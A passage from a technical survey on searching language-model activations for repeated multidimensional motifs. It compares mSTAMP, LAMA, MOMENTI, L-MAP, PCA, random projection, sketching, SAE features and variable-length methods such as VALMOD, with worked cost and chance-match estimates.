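where δ_1 is the smallest distance between windows i and j in any dimension, δ_2 the second smallest, and so on. (Here k counts dimensions, whereas in a k-motiflet it counts windows.) For each k, the smallest D_k(i, j) over all admissible j gives one entry of a matrix profile, so the algorithm produces d profiles in a single run.

Take two pairs of windows in a four-dimensional series:

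| Pair | Sorted distances | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.7, 2.9, 3.1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.37 | 1.80 |
| B | 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4 | 1.10 | 1.15 | 1.20 | 1.25 |

Pair A is the best motif in one or two dimensions, and pair B is the best in three or four. The best motif in three dimensions therefore does not necessarily contain the best motif in two.

Sorting the distances makes it unnecessary to try every subset of dimensions, because the k smallest distances always have the smallest average. There are 8,436 ways to choose three dimensions from 38, but about 3.6 × 10²⁹ ways to choose ten from 4,096.

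A user can also exclude or require specific dimensions. Yeh and colleagues give the example of sleep recordings that track both eyes, which usually move together, so the two signals tend to produce a strong but meaningless two-dimensional motif. The outlier dimensions described earlier also rise and fall together, which is another reason to remove them first.

### Choosing k

The average D_k can only stay the same or grow as k increases, so the smallest value doesn't indicate the right k. One option is to plot the best value for each k and look for an elbow, where the curve starts to rise sharply. In an artificial series with six dimensions, two of which contained a planted motif, the curve jumped after k = 2.

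The other option is minimum description length, which picks the k that allows the most compression. Two series of ten four-bit numbers take 80 bits to store. If the second differs from the first by only 0 or 1 at each step, the first series and the differences take 40 + 10 = 50 bits. Only matching dimensions save space this way, so the total should be smallest when k equals the number of matching dimensions.

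In a test with a planted four-dimensional motif, this method almost always found it, even with 256 irrelevant random walks, while a search over all dimensions usually failed. Results on real recordings have been worse. *Discovering Leitmotifs in Multidimensional Time Series* reports that selecting channels by description length favours noisy or nearly constant ones. In one film soundtrack, this caused mSTAMP to return a quiet fade-out in the loudness channel.

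For activations, the description length should also include the bits needed to record which dimensions match. Naming ten dimensions out of 4,096 takes about 98 bits, compared with 13 bits for three out of 38. Without these bits, description length would favour dimensions that match by chance.

### The cost at 4,096 dimensions

mSTAMP takes time proportional to n² · d log d and memory proportional to n · d. Sorting 4,096 distances takes roughly 49,000 comparisons per pair of windows, about 250 times as many as sorting 38. For a million tokens, that makes 2.5 × 10¹⁶ comparisons, in addition to the distance calculations. The matrix-multiplication shortcut no longer helps, even for plain Euclidean distance, because it adds up the dimensions before anyone can rank them.

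The measured running times for mSTAMP are discouraging. In *Learnable Matrix Profile for Motif Discovery on Multivariate Time Series* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), mSTAMP took about an hour with 10 dimensions of sensor data from a water-distribution test system and eight hours with 50.

Storing 4,096 profiles for a million windows takes 16 gigabytes at four bytes per entry, and storing the positions of the neighbours takes another 16 gigabytes. Recording which dimensions matched, for every window and every k, would take about 17 terabytes. It is better to recompute the matching dimensions afterwards for the few pairs of interest.

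Limiting the search to k ≤ 100 would help with both problems. Finding the 100 smallest distances doesn't require a full sort, and 100 profiles take only 0.4 gigabytes.

### Matches by chance

Some of the 4,096 dimensions will match in almost any pair of windows, which is a larger problem than the amount of computation. The following table shows how many dimensions would correlate above 0.9 in unrelated windows, again assuming independent, normally distributed values. The last column gives the largest number to expect anywhere in a 2,000-token text.

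| Window length | Average pair | Largest among two million pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 tokens | 205 | About 275 |
| 8 tokens | 5 | About 19 |
| 16 tokens | 0.004 | 2 |

If a real motif in eight-token windows has a correlation of 0.9 in ten of 4,096 dimensions, an unrelated pair of windows somewhere in the text will probably have correlations of at least 0.94 in ten dimensions, and mSTAMP will rank that pair first. With only 38 dimensions, the unrelated pair's threshold would drop from 0.94 to 0.67, and the real motif would rank well above it.

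At a correlation of 0.9, a motif would need roughly 30 matching dimensions to beat the best chance pair over the same number of dimensions (k), and about 130 to be found by a search over all dimensions. Selecting dimensions therefore helps find motifs between these sizes, but neither method finds very small ones. Sixteen-token windows lower the requirement to about four matching dimensions.

These estimates are probably optimistic. Activations at neighbouring tokens resemble each other, so a 16-token window contains fewer than 16 independent values per dimension. Dimensions that move together also tend to match together, which makes chance matches across many dimensions more common.

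Testing each dimension for significance is impractical. *Higher-Order Functional Networks from Event Time Series* (2025) compared four-part patterns with shuffled data at the usual threshold of p < 0.05 and found between 75 and about 11,000 false patterns per artificial sequence, depending on the settings. Standard corrections for multiple testing removed them, but with only 1,000 shuffled sequences, the smallest possible p-value was too large for any three- or four-part pattern to meet the corrected threshold. For 4,096 dimensions, the simplest correction lowers the threshold to 0.05/4,096, which requires at least 81,919 sets of surrogate data. It is easier to run the whole search on surrogate data and compare the best average at each k with the one from the real data, since chance matches then affect both searches equally.

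### Why the choice of coordinates matters

Searching for motifs in a subset of dimensions only makes sense if individual coordinates are meaningful. Suppose two activations differ by (0, 2), so they match in the first coordinate. Rotating both by 45 degrees changes the difference to (−√2, √2). The Euclidean distance is still 2, but the closest-matching coordinate now differs by about 1.4 instead of 0. A rotation can change which pair is closest in the best k coordinates, even though it preserves the full distance.

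The residual stream of many models can be rotated without changing their outputs, as long as the token vectors, every layer and the output matrix all share the same rotation (*ARO*, 2026). *QuaRot* (2024) uses this to make models easier to compress. LayerNorm, which is older than RMSNorm and also subtracts the average of the coordinates, breaks this symmetry, but according to *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026), models with LayerNorm can be rewritten in an equivalent form that uses RMSNorm.

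A computation could lie along directions that mix many coordinates. Suppose it occupies ten directions, each spread evenly over all 4,096 coordinates, and unrelated activity of the same strength fills the other directions. The computation then accounts for about 0.24% of the variance in every coordinate. No coordinate matches noticeably better than the others, so no choice of k can isolate the computation.

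In trained models, the original coordinates differ somewhat from randomly chosen ones. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) measured kurtosis, which indicates how common extreme values are. If a model's features pointed in random directions, the coordinates of an activation should follow a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. In a 200-million-parameter model the kurtosis was far higher, but randomly rotating the activations brought it almost exactly to 3. Rotating the model itself barely changed its accuracy at predicting text, so the model can work without its original coordinates.

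Elhage and colleagues suspected that the preference for certain dimensions comes from Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales the update to each weight separately. A later LessWrong post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, supports this explanation with evidence that small models trained with plain stochastic gradient descent instead of Adam did not develop the preference.

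High kurtosis is only weak support for picking coordinates, because it can come from a few outlier dimensions and doesn't show that ordinary computations line up with the remaining coordinates. *Transformer Dynamics* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2025) found that single coordinates change smoothly from layer to layer. But each layer only adds to the residual stream, so other directions could well change smoothly too.

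A simple test is to repeat the search after several random rotations of the activation space. If the occurrences of the best ten-dimensional motif match as closely in the rotated coordinates, the original coordinates probably weren't special.

### Neurons and SAE features

The small network inside each layer, often called an MLP, has better candidates. It computes

F(x) = W_out σ(W_in x),

where W_in and W_out are matrices of weights. The function σ acts on each intermediate value separately, and these values are the MLP's neurons. Rotating them before σ would generally change the output, so the network itself determines which coordinates to use.

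*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as SAE features do. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made verbs agree with their subjects. In a task that went from a city to its state and then to the state capital, small sets of neurons represented the intermediate steps, and changing them changed the answer. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites work that found small sets of neurons for arithmetic, such as neurons that detect the range a number falls in, and a search for repeated carrying could reasonably start with these neurons.

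Even so, a circuit of 100 neurons may have only a few in any one layer, too few to stand out in eight-token windows. There are also more neurons to search, with 14,336 per layer in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

SAE features are the other candidate, but not all of them are useful. For MLP layers, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports many features that were easier to interpret than neurons and many that never became active.

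Sparse features create a new kind of false match. If a feature is inactive throughout two windows, the windows' Euclidean distance in that feature is zero. When most features are inactive, the k best dimensions will all be inactive, and nearly every pair of windows will look like a perfect match. Z-normalisation doesn't solve this, because an inactive feature has a standard deviation of zero. The search should therefore consider only features that are active in at least one of the two windows, and reject pairs with fewer than k such features.

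### Newer methods

None of the published tests comes close to 4,096 dimensions. The largest, in *MOMENTI* (Ceccarello, Monaco and Silvestri, 2025), used 288, of which 256 were random walks added as noise. MOMENTI hashes each dimension separately and computes distances only for pairs of subsequences that share a hash in at least k dimensions. With a permitted failure rate of 1%, it took 8 seconds on a song with 32 frequency bands, compared with 84 seconds for a standard version of mSTAMP. MOMENTI also found the right motif in every test with added noise.

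MOMENTI's speed depends on k, the number of matching dimensions, being small. If two windows have a 90% chance of sharing a hash in each matching dimension, they share one in every matching dimension 66% of the time when k is 4, but only 0.003% of the time when k is 100. With its default settings, MOMENTI would not meet its stopping rule when k is 100, so it would end up comparing every pair of windows.

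*Discovering Leitmotifs in Multidimensional Time Series* introduces **LAMA**, which looks for motif sets instead of pairs. With mSTAMP's approach, each pair in a set can match in different dimensions. In one boxing example, two windows shared a punch, but each resembled a third window only in footwork. LAMA requires all members of a set to match in the same dimensions.

To build a set of five windows, LAMA first finds each window's four nearest neighbours in every dimension separately. For each window, it ranks the dimensions by the distance to the fourth neighbour and keeps the few with the smallest distances. The window and its four neighbours from the top-ranked dimension become a candidate set. LAMA measures each candidate set's extent in the dimensions it kept for that window and returns the set with the smallest extent. This is a heuristic, so a better set may exist.

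The accompanying benchmark has 14 recordings, including music, motion capture and birdsong, with up to 93 dimensions. The researchers labelled the repeats by hand and gave each method the correct settings where it could use them. A returned window counted as correct if it overlapped a labelled repeat by at least half. Precision is the share of returned windows that were correct, and recall is the share of labelled repeats found.

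| Method | Mean precision | Mean recall |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 88.7% | 95.1% |
| K-Motifs (fixed radius), all dimensions | 76.8% | 82.6% |
| mSTAMP, correct k supplied | 53.9% | 36.7% |
| mSTAMP, k from description length | 46.2% | 29.0% |

The recall figures are unfair to mSTAMP because it returns only pairs, while the recordings contain 3 to 20 repeats each. The second row matters more for activations, because the method that came second used every dimension, so choosing dimensions badly can be worse than using them all. Z-normalised distance also did better than cosine and plain Euclidean distance on this benchmark, because those two were sensitive to stretches with little variation. This is evidence against the earlier advice for activations, although these recordings have far fewer dimensions.

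LAMA relies on one dimension to find its candidates, which is risky when there are thousands to choose from. In a 2,000-token text with eight-token windows, chance alone would typically give a window four neighbours with correlations of about 0.95 or more in at least one of the 4,096 dimensions. Those neighbours could displace the members of a real motif.

**L-MAP**, the learnable matrix profile of Lin and colleagues, replaces the distance between windows with a learned one. It describes each window by the strength of its frequencies in every dimension and hashes similar windows into the same bucket. It then trains a graph neural network to place windows from the same bucket close together and windows from different buckets far apart. The network treats each dimension as a node connected to all the others. Finally, L-MAP clusters the windows by where the network places them and scores each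 window by how well it fits the nearest cluster.

The researchers judged the motifs by how well they helped classify labelled recordings, which does not show whether the repeats are real. L-MAP was best or tied for best on 13 of 15 datasets. On the dataset with the most dimensions, 61, it scored 76.6%, the same as a method that searches single dimensions. The researchers ran LAMA on all dimensions, so its main feature was not used. In timing tests with up to 100 dimensions, L-MAP was much faster than the other methods.

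As described, L-MAP's network looks unsuitable for activations. It applies the same weights to every dimension, connects all dimensions equally and averages the results. With 4,096 dimensions, the first graph step replaces each dimension's values with something close to the overall average, so a pattern in ten dimensions would almost vanish. The output also doesn't depend on which dimension has which curve, so it would stay the same if dimensions 7 and 900 swapped theirs.

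## Reducing the dimension before the search

One can compress every activation once, before the search begins, instead of choosing dimensions for each pair of windows. Reducing 4,096 dimensions to 50 cuts the search's arithmetic by a factor of about 80. This makes little practical difference for a million tokens, where the full search takes about a minute, but it can save weeks for a billion.

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the best method to try first, as long as the program rechecks its best candidates in all 4,096 dimensions. Random projection has only a weak mathematical guarantee. Learned embeddings tend to smooth activations over time, which can remove the short patterns a motif search looks for. Nobody seems to have compared these methods for motif search on activations, so this ranking is based on algebra and on studies done for other purposes.

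### What the reduction has to preserve

A motif search depends only on the ranking of window distances, so a reduction that halved every distance would leave the motifs unchanged. Researchers usually judge a reduction by how much variance it keeps, or by how well they can reconstruct the original data from it. But a reduction could keep 99% of the variance and still change which pair of windows is closest, in which case the search would return the wrong pair.

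To check how well the reduction preserves the ranking of neighbours, one can take 1,000 random windows, find each one's nearest neighbour using all the dimensions, and count how often that neighbour is still among the ten nearest after the reduction. For a million tokens this takes seconds on a GPU. The sample should include some weak matches of the kind one hopes to find, such as the same calculation with different digits, because matches between copied passages will survive almost any reduction.

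### Principal component analysis

PCA finds the direction in which the activations vary most, then the perpendicular direction in which they vary most, and so on. Keeping the first k directions turns each activation into k numbers. No other linear method with k numbers reconstructs the data more accurately, but PCA can still change the ranking of distances between activations.

Suppose a text has 2,000 tokens and its activations have two dimensions. The first alternates between 10 and −10, perhaps because of a regular layout. The second holds random values with variance 1, except that one eight-token stretch occurs twice, an even number of tokens apart. A search over both dimensions finds this pair at distance zero, while other pairs an even number of tokens apart have an average squared distance of 16. PCA with k = 1 keeps only the first dimension, which has 99% of the variance. Each window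 then matches about half of the others perfectly, so the motif is tied with roughly a million other pairs.

Real activations may have a similar problem. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) found that networks can represent some features much more strongly than others, depending on how complex and common the features are and when the network learned them. Simpler features tend to account for more of the variance. A follow-up, *Representation biases* (2025), reports that the gap between an easy and a hard feature narrows if the network learns the hard one first. It also warns that, because of such biases, PCA can draw attention to only some of the features a system uses. It is unknown whether recurring computations in language models lie in the low-variance directions.

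Outlier dimensions cause a more predictable failure. If a dimension reaches 3,818 at one token in a thousand, as in the earlier example, its variance is about 14,600. If the other 4,095 dimensions each have a variance of 1, the first principal component is almost entirely that one dimension and accounts for 78% of the total variance. The outliers must therefore be removed before PCA as well as before the search.

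PCA does have a useful property for searching. The squared distance between two windows splits exactly into a part from the directions kept and a part from the directions dropped:

D² = D²_kept + D²_dropped.

The reduced distance therefore never exceeds the full distance. A program can find the closest pair in the reduced data and compute that pair's full distance. Any pair whose reduced distance is larger than that full distance cannot be the motif pair, so the program checks only the remaining pairs in all dimensions, and the result is exact. The time saved depends on the data. In the two-dimensional example, about half of all pairs would need checking.

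### Random projection

A random projection multiplies each activation by a table of random numbers with d rows and k columns. It ignores the data, so it can't favour high-variance directions as PCA does. The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that, for a large enough k, some such projection changes every squared distance among N points by at most a fraction ε. *Improving the Johnson-Lindenstrauss Lemma* (2010) gives a version due to Dasgupta and Gupta, which is equivalent to

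k ≥ 4 ln N / (ε²/2 − ε³/3).

For a million tokens, ln N is 13.8, so the numerator is 55.3. With ε = 0.2, the denominator is 0.0173 and k is about 3,200. The original number of dimensions does not appear in the formula, and the required k grows only slowly with the number of tokens:

| Tokens | ε = 10% | ε = 20% | ε = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 6,500 | 1,750 | 365 |
| 1 million | 11,800 | 3,200 | 660 |
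| 1 billion | 17,800 | 4,800 | 995 |

Starting from 4,096 dimensions, the guarantee saves few dimensions at 20% and none at 10%. It never applies to 50 dimensions, because a million tokens need more than 330 even as ε approaches 100%. The function *sklearn.random_projection.johnson_lindenstrauss_min_dim* in the Python library scikit-learn computes the same minimum. In one scikit-learn example, random projection cuts a collection of newsgroup posts from 56,436 dimensions to 10,000 while keeping distances reasonably intact, but 10,000 is still more than twice the length of a Llama 3 activation.

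The guarantee also does little to preserve the ranking of pairs by distance. A 20% distortion in squared distance is only about 10% in distance, but it can shrink one distance and stretch another. The order of two pairs is certain to stay the same only if one squared distance is at least 1.2/0.8 = 1.5 times the other. With ε = 0.5, the ratio has to be at least 3.

Larsen and Nelson (2016) proved in *Optimality of the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma* that some sets of points need as many dimensions as the lemma requires, up to a constant factor, even with non-linear maps. But this is a worst case. If the activations lie in a 50-dimensional subspace, projecting onto it preserves every distance exactly. In practice, large reductions depend on the data having far fewer effective dimensions than coordinates.

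### From single activations to windows

The lemma applies to distances between single activations, but it extends to windows if the distance is plain Euclidean. The squared distance between two windows is the sum of the squared distances at each step, so if the projection changes each of these by at most 20%, it changes the sum by at most 20% too. One projection of the N activations therefore works for every window length. The same holds for cosine distance if one scales the activations to length one before projecting and does not rescale them afterwards.

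Z-normalised distances have no such guarantee, because a projection mixes dimensions before the program can rescale them. Take two four-step windows with two dimensions:

| | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Window A | 10, −10, 10, −10 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |
| Window B | −10, 10, −10, 10 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |

The windows are opposites in dimension 1 and identical in dimension 2, so their squared z-normalised distance is half the maximum. Summing the two dimensions leaves the squared Euclidean distance at 1,600, but dimension 1 is the larger and dominates the sum. The summed curves therefore have a correlation of −0.98, and their squared z-normalised distance rises to 99% of its maximum.

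One way to avoid this problem is to z-normalise each window first and project it as a single vector of 32,768 numbers. The lemma then applies to the windows, and projecting to 3,200 dimensions would reduce their size tenfold at 20% distortion.

### When all distances look alike

In a space with many dimensions, a point's nearest and farthest neighbours can be almost equally far away. This is called distance concentration. A squared distance is a sum over coordinates, and when many independent terms go into a sum, their random variations largely cancel. If two windows differ in D independent, normally distributed coordinates of equal variance, the standard deviation of their squared distance, as a share of the mean, is

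√(2/D).

For eight-token windows with 4,096 dimensions per token, D is 32,768 and the spread is 0.8%. Among 2,000 unrelated windows, the squared distances to the nearest and farthest would differ from the average by only about 2.7%.

Concentration of distances does not necessarily hurt a motif search, because a real match of moderate strength stands out when unrelated windows are all about equally far apart. The search suffers when the match is confined to a few dimensions, or when the reduction adds errors larger than the differences that matter.

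Random projection adds such errors. If two eight-token windows differ in unrelated directions at each step, projecting them to k dimensions changes their squared distance by a random error of about √(2/(8k)). The next table starts from the same independent coordinates and shows how much closer than average the closest of two million unrelated pairs would look after projection. A real motif ranks first only if its windows look closer than that pair.

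| Dimensions per token | Typical spread | Closest unrelated pair |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 (no projection) | 0.8% | 4% closer |
| 500 | 2.2% | 11% closer |
| 50 | 7% | 31% closer |

After projection to 50 dimensions, the distances to the nearest and farthest neighbours appear to differ much more, but almost all of the extra contrast is error rather than improvement.

Real activations have correlated dimensions, so their distances should concentrate less than if the dimensions were independent. One can measure this by computing all pairwise squared distances among 1,000 windows from unrelated texts, using the preprocessing and distance planned for the search. The windows should come from similar positions in their texts, since the intrinsic dimension rises along a text. If v is the standard deviation of the squared distances divided by their mean, each window has about 2/v² effective independent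 coordinates. For example, v = 0.05 would mean about 800, or 100 per token if the window's eight tokens vary independently.

A low number suggests that PCA could discard most directions without changing typical distances much. It does not rule out a motif in a low-variance direction, because such directions barely affect the number either. The earlier test, with copies of one passage in different contexts, is therefore worth running both before and after the reduction.

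### Sketching

A sketch is a compact summary of data that can be used to estimate certain quantities. *Sketching Multidimensional Time Series for Fast Discord Mining* (Yeh, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) uses one to look for discords, the windows farthest from their nearest neighbours. The method z-normalises every dimension, assigns each at random to one of about √d groups, flips the signs of about half of them at random, and adds up the dimensions within each group. For 4,096 dimensions, this gives 64 summed series, each combining about 64 dimensions. The program searches these series, then checks the original dimensions in the group with the discord to find which one caused it.

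On 10,000 random walks, each with 10,000 values, the method was 50 times faster than an exact search and almost always returned a window among the top 0.01% by nearest-neighbour distance. On recordings from two water systems, it was three to four times faster. It was worse than the exact search at detecting attacks in one system (a score of 0.76 against 0.83, where guessing gives 0.5) and better in the other (0.72 against 0.62). The exact search finds better discords by definition, so its lower score in the other system shows that the most unusual window isn't always an attack.

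The accuracy guarantee is useless for short windows of activations. The general version requires a discord's distance to exceed m·d^(1/4)/√δ, where δ is the permitted chance of failure. With m = 8 and d = 4,096, this threshold is at least 64, but the z-normalised distance between two eight-step windows cannot exceed 5.7. Yeh and colleagues call the general bound crude and prove a better one for series that repeat a noisy cycle, but activations generally don't repeat in this way.

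Motifs are also harder to sketch than discords. A large anomaly in one dimension can still show up in a sum of 64 dimensions. But if two windows match perfectly in one dimension and are unrelated in the other 63, their sums have an expected correlation of only 1/64. Sketching could therefore work for motifs that involve most dimensions, but not for those that involve only a few. With plain Euclidean distance, the sketch is a fast random projection, with errors similar to those of other random projections.

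### SAE features

An SAE usually increases the number of dimensions but leaves most of them at zero. The SAEs in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* have about 16,000 features, of which roughly 20 are active at each token. If features were active at random, two tokens would share 0.025 active features on average, so most pairs would share none and a program could skip them.

The ranking of distances can change for several reasons. These SAEs miss about 25% of the variance of activations in Gemma 2 2B, and the missing part may contain the motif. Small changes in an activation can also switch a feature on or off. And an SAE often splits one concept into several features. Suppose two features have directions with a cosine similarity of 0.95, and two activations differ only in which of these features is active, with strength 1 in each case. The squared distance between the activations is 0.1, but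 the squared distance between their lists of features is 2.

*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (November 2025) uses a contrastive loss to keep 20% of the features, called high-level, steady from token to token. The loss rewards similarity between these features at neighbouring tokens and penalises similarity between tokens from different texts. The researchers measured smoothness by each feature's largest jump between neighbouring tokens, relative to the change in the activation. High-level features scored 0.10 in Gemma 2 2B, compared with 0.15 for the corresponding features of an SAE without this loss. In the much smaller Pythia-160m, the scores were 0.09 and 0.12.

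Smoother features suit window matching because two windows are more likely to still match when one is shifted by a token, but they would also need a longer exclusion zone. The high-level features cluster by question and by subject, so a search over them would probably return windows on the same topic. The search could miss a computation that takes one or two tokens, such as carrying a digit.

The SAE as a whole keeps the fast structure. Its low-level features are less smooth than those of the comparison SAE (0.15 against 0.12 in Gemma), and a word's part of speech can still be identified from them. When the researchers instead paired each token with a random one up to about 25 tokens earlier, the SAE became better at identifying which question a token came from and worse at identifying parts of speech, by about ten percentage points each. It therefore makes sense to search the two groups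 of features separately and compare the results.

Averaging over a whole conversational turn smooths further. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* describes this average as a low-pass filter, which keeps slow changes and removes fast ones. An SAE trained on such averages reconstructed single tokens worse than an output of all zeros would have. A motif search over 4 to 16 tokens depends mostly on the fast changes that this filter removes.

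### Learned embeddings

CEBRA, introduced in *Learnable latent embeddings for joint behavioral and neural analysis* (2022), compresses recordings from animals' brains with a small neural network trained with a contrastive loss. The user decides which moments should end up close together, based on time, the animal's behaviour, or both. Unlike PCA, the network can capture curved structure in the data, but distances in its output depend on the training pairs and have no fixed relation to distances between the original activations.

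Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, applied this approach to language models. They recorded one activation per sentence of written reasoning and trained CEBRA to place neighbouring sentences close together. They then fitted a model in which the text moves between a few states, each with its own linear rule for predicting the next embedding. A similar model using PCA predicted about as well in some settings, but it switched states rapidly and broke the reasoning into short segments. They preferred CEBRA because it gave the best balance between prediction and stable states.

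The paper also gives a mathematical condition for CEBRA to predict better than PCA. The condition held in 16 of 24 cases for reasoning models and 4 of 16 for their base models, although the appendix also states that it held in every case. It compares upper limits on the two methods' errors, and a smaller upper limit doesn't guarantee a smaller error. The case for CEBRA is therefore empirical, and it concerns long-lasting states rather than repeated sequences.

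Some of that stability comes from how the embedding is trained. When Harrasse and colleagues replaced neighbouring sentences with random, non-neighbouring ones from the same answer, the chance of staying in the same state on grade-school mathematics problems fell from 0.74 to 0.50 for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen base model and from 0.82 to 0.76 for the reasoning version. The reasoning models remained more stable than the base models in all 12 settings, which supports the study's main conclusion. The drops matter for a motif search because the embedding can make neighbouring steps look alike when the original activations do not.

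Training the network on pairs of known repeats instead, such as two carried digits, would not fully solve this, because it would tune the network to patterns the researcher had already described. Any motif found in a learned embedding needs a second check in the original activations.

### How much time it saves

The dimension-by-dimension search takes time proportional to the number of dimensions. Reducing 4,096 dimensions to 50 would cut the time to search a billion tokens on 40 GPUs from about 2,000 days to about 25. The matrix-multiplication shortcut gains less from the reduction. Its multiplication time would fall from 19 days to about six hours, but sliding the windows would still take roughly ten hours, so the search would take most of a day.

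Storage falls from 8.2 terabytes to 100 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a large server. PCA adds little computation, since one can find the directions from a sample of a million tokens in about a second of GPU time and then project the remaining tokens onto them.

No published result shows that 50 dimensions preserve the ranking of windows in a language model. It is safer to increase k until most of the sampled nearest neighbours are still nearest neighbours after the reduction, keep several thousand candidate pairs instead of one, and rank those pairs again by their full distances. The second ranking removes false matches but cannot recover a motif that is missing from the candidates.

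## Choosing the window length, or searching every length

Searching a range of window lengths, such as 4 to 32 tokens, is safer than picking one, because a search at the wrong length can miss a repeat completely. With a distance that isn't z-normalised, searching all 29 lengths in a million tokens should take about two minutes on one GPU, roughly twice as long as searching a single length. Ranking matches of different lengths is harder, because shorter windows produce closer matches by chance. The main methods for searching many lengths were made for one-dimensional series, and nobody seems to have tried them on activations.

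### What a wrong length does

Suppose a model writes "7 + 5 = 12, so write 2 and carry 1" in one place and "8 + 6 = 14, so write 4 and carry 1" in another. If every word, number and symbol is one token, each step takes 12 tokens. A two-token window fits only short transitions such as ", so", which are common in written explanations, so they will make up most of the closest pairs. A 40-token window includes 28 tokens of surrounding text, perhaps a question about apples in one place and an invoice in the other.

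As a rough illustration, suppose the two steps are 30% closer in squared distance than unrelated text, their surroundings are unrelated, and each token contributes 100 independent coordinates, as in an earlier example. The table shows how much closer than average the repeat looks, compared with the closest of the two million unrelated pairs in a 2,000-token text.

| Window length | The repeat | Closest unrelated pair |
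|---|---|---|
| 4 | 30% | 31% |
| 8 | 30% | 23% |
| 12 | 30% | 19% |
| 16 | 23% | 16% |
| 32 | 11% | 12% |
| 64 | 6% | 8% |

The search finds the repeat at 8, 12 and 16 tokens and misses it at the other lengths. The repeat stands out most at its true length, measured in standard deviations of the unrelated distances. A window half or twice that length keeps 71% of the margin. Searching only the lengths 4, 8, 16 and 32 would therefore keep at least 84% of the margin for any repeat between 4 and 32 tokens, which is enough for a first look.

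Motif search in sensor data is also sensitive to window length. *Matrix Profile XX*, by Madrid, Imani and colleagues, searched a recording of a sleeping man's eye movements for blinks. Earlier research suggested a length of 1.5 to 2.5 seconds, and a search at 2.5 seconds found a blink. A search at 5 seconds found a second kind of blink elsewhere in the recording. Small changes in length usually leave the motif where it is, but at some length it jumps to a different place.

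The right number of tokens also depends on the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. Ignoring spaces, "127 + 385 = 512" takes 11 tokens if each digit gets its own token, but 5 if the tokenizer keeps up to three digits together. A window length that works for one model may therefore not work for another. Even within one text, sums with larger numbers can take more tokens, and matching them with shorter sums requires a distance measure that can stretch time.

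### Comparing distances across lengths

Distances alone don't show whether a pair of eight-token windows at distance 3 is a better match than a pair of 16-token windows at distance 4. Squared Euclidean distance adds one term per step, so it never falls as windows get longer. Z-normalised distance can fall, because each new step changes the means and standard deviations. For example, the windows (0, 1) and (1, 0) are mirror images with a z-normalised distance of 2.8. Appending 10 to both reduces the distance to 0.3, because the shared jump now dominates both shapes.

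The usual correction divides the distance by the square root of the window length. For z-normalised windows this gives

d_z / √m = √(2(1 − r)),

which depends only on the correlation r. For Euclidean distance, it gives the root of the average squared difference per step. Linardi, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Matrix Profile X*, tested the correction on two series that they shortened by keeping every second value, every third value and so on, up to every sixth. The uncorrected distance favoured the shortest versions, and dividing by the length itself favoured the longest. Dividing by the square root gave nearly the same value throughout.

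That test followed a single pair, whereas a motif is the closest of millions of pairs. An average over four steps varies more than an average over 64, so the closest of many short pairs will look closer by luck than the closest of many long ones. *Ranking and significance of variable-length similarity-based time series motifs* (Serrà, Serra and colleagues, 2015) found that length-normalised distances still depend on length, and that the smallest distances are affected most. In the table above, the closest unrelated pair of four-token windows is 31% closer than average, so even after the square-root correction it would rank ahead of the real 12-token repeat, which is 30% closer.

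Serrà and colleagues model the distances with a beta distribution whose three parameters change with the length, and use it to rank motifs and judge their significance. For activations, a simpler option is to search an equal amount of unrelated text at the same lengths, then rank each motif by how much smaller its distance is than that of the closest pair of the same length in the unrelated text.

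### VALMOD

Searching each length separately takes a lot of computation. According to *Efficient Discovery of Variable-length Time Series Motifs with Large Length Range*, searching about 10,000 lengths in a series of ten million values takes about as much as searching one length in a series of a billion values.

VALMOD, the algorithm that Linardi and colleagues introduced, saves most of this work by using lower bounds, values that the true distance cannot fall below. Suppose two windows of length m have a correlation of q, and the program extends both by k steps. In the best case the new steps match perfectly, and only the mismatch in the original steps remains. If q is positive, the new z-normalised distance is therefore at least

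√(m(1 − q²)) · σ_m / σ_(m+k),

where σ_m and σ_(m+k) are the first window's standard deviations before and after the extension. If q is zero or negative, the first factor is √m.

The ratio σ_m / σ_(m+k) is the same for all of the first window's possible neighbours. Ranking the neighbours by their lower bounds therefore gives the same order at every length, and the program can store just the first few:

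1. Compute the full matrix profile at the shortest length. For every window, store the neighbours (five, for example) with the smallest lower bounds.
2. Lengthen every window by one step and update only the stored distances and bounds.
3. If a window's smallest stored distance is below its largest stored bound, accept that neighbour as the nearest. All the neighbours left out have bounds at least as large.
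4. Otherwise, recompute the window's distances only if its largest stored bound is below the best distance found so far for any window.

In one example, the stored distances for a window run from 2.34 to 3.19 and its largest lower bound is 3.18, so 2.34 is the true minimum. For another window, the smallest stored distance is 24.07 and the largest lower bound is 20.69. That window might have a neighbour closer than 24.07, but not one closer than 20.69, so it can't belong to the motif pair, because the first window already has a neighbour at 2.34.

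The tests used recordings of heart, muscle and brain activity, electricity use, and astronomical objects. VALMOD was up to 20 times faster than earlier methods, which often failed to finish within 24 hours. With default settings, searching every window length from 1,024 to 1,124 took 2.5 to 3 hours on a four-core computer.

*Matrix Profile Goes MAD* (Linardi, Zhu et al., 2020) later measured how often the shortcut fails. VALMOD recomputed none of the distance profiles in three of the five datasets and at most 0.20% in the other two, the muscle and astronomical recordings. Both recordings are noisy, and VALMOD ran out of time on both when the range of lengths was widest.

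### The pan matrix profile

VALMOD is guaranteed to find only the closest pair of windows at each length. The pan matrix profile contains every window's nearest-neighbour distance at every length, with one row per length. Madrid and colleagues plot it as a heat map, with position on the horizontal axis and window length on the vertical axis.

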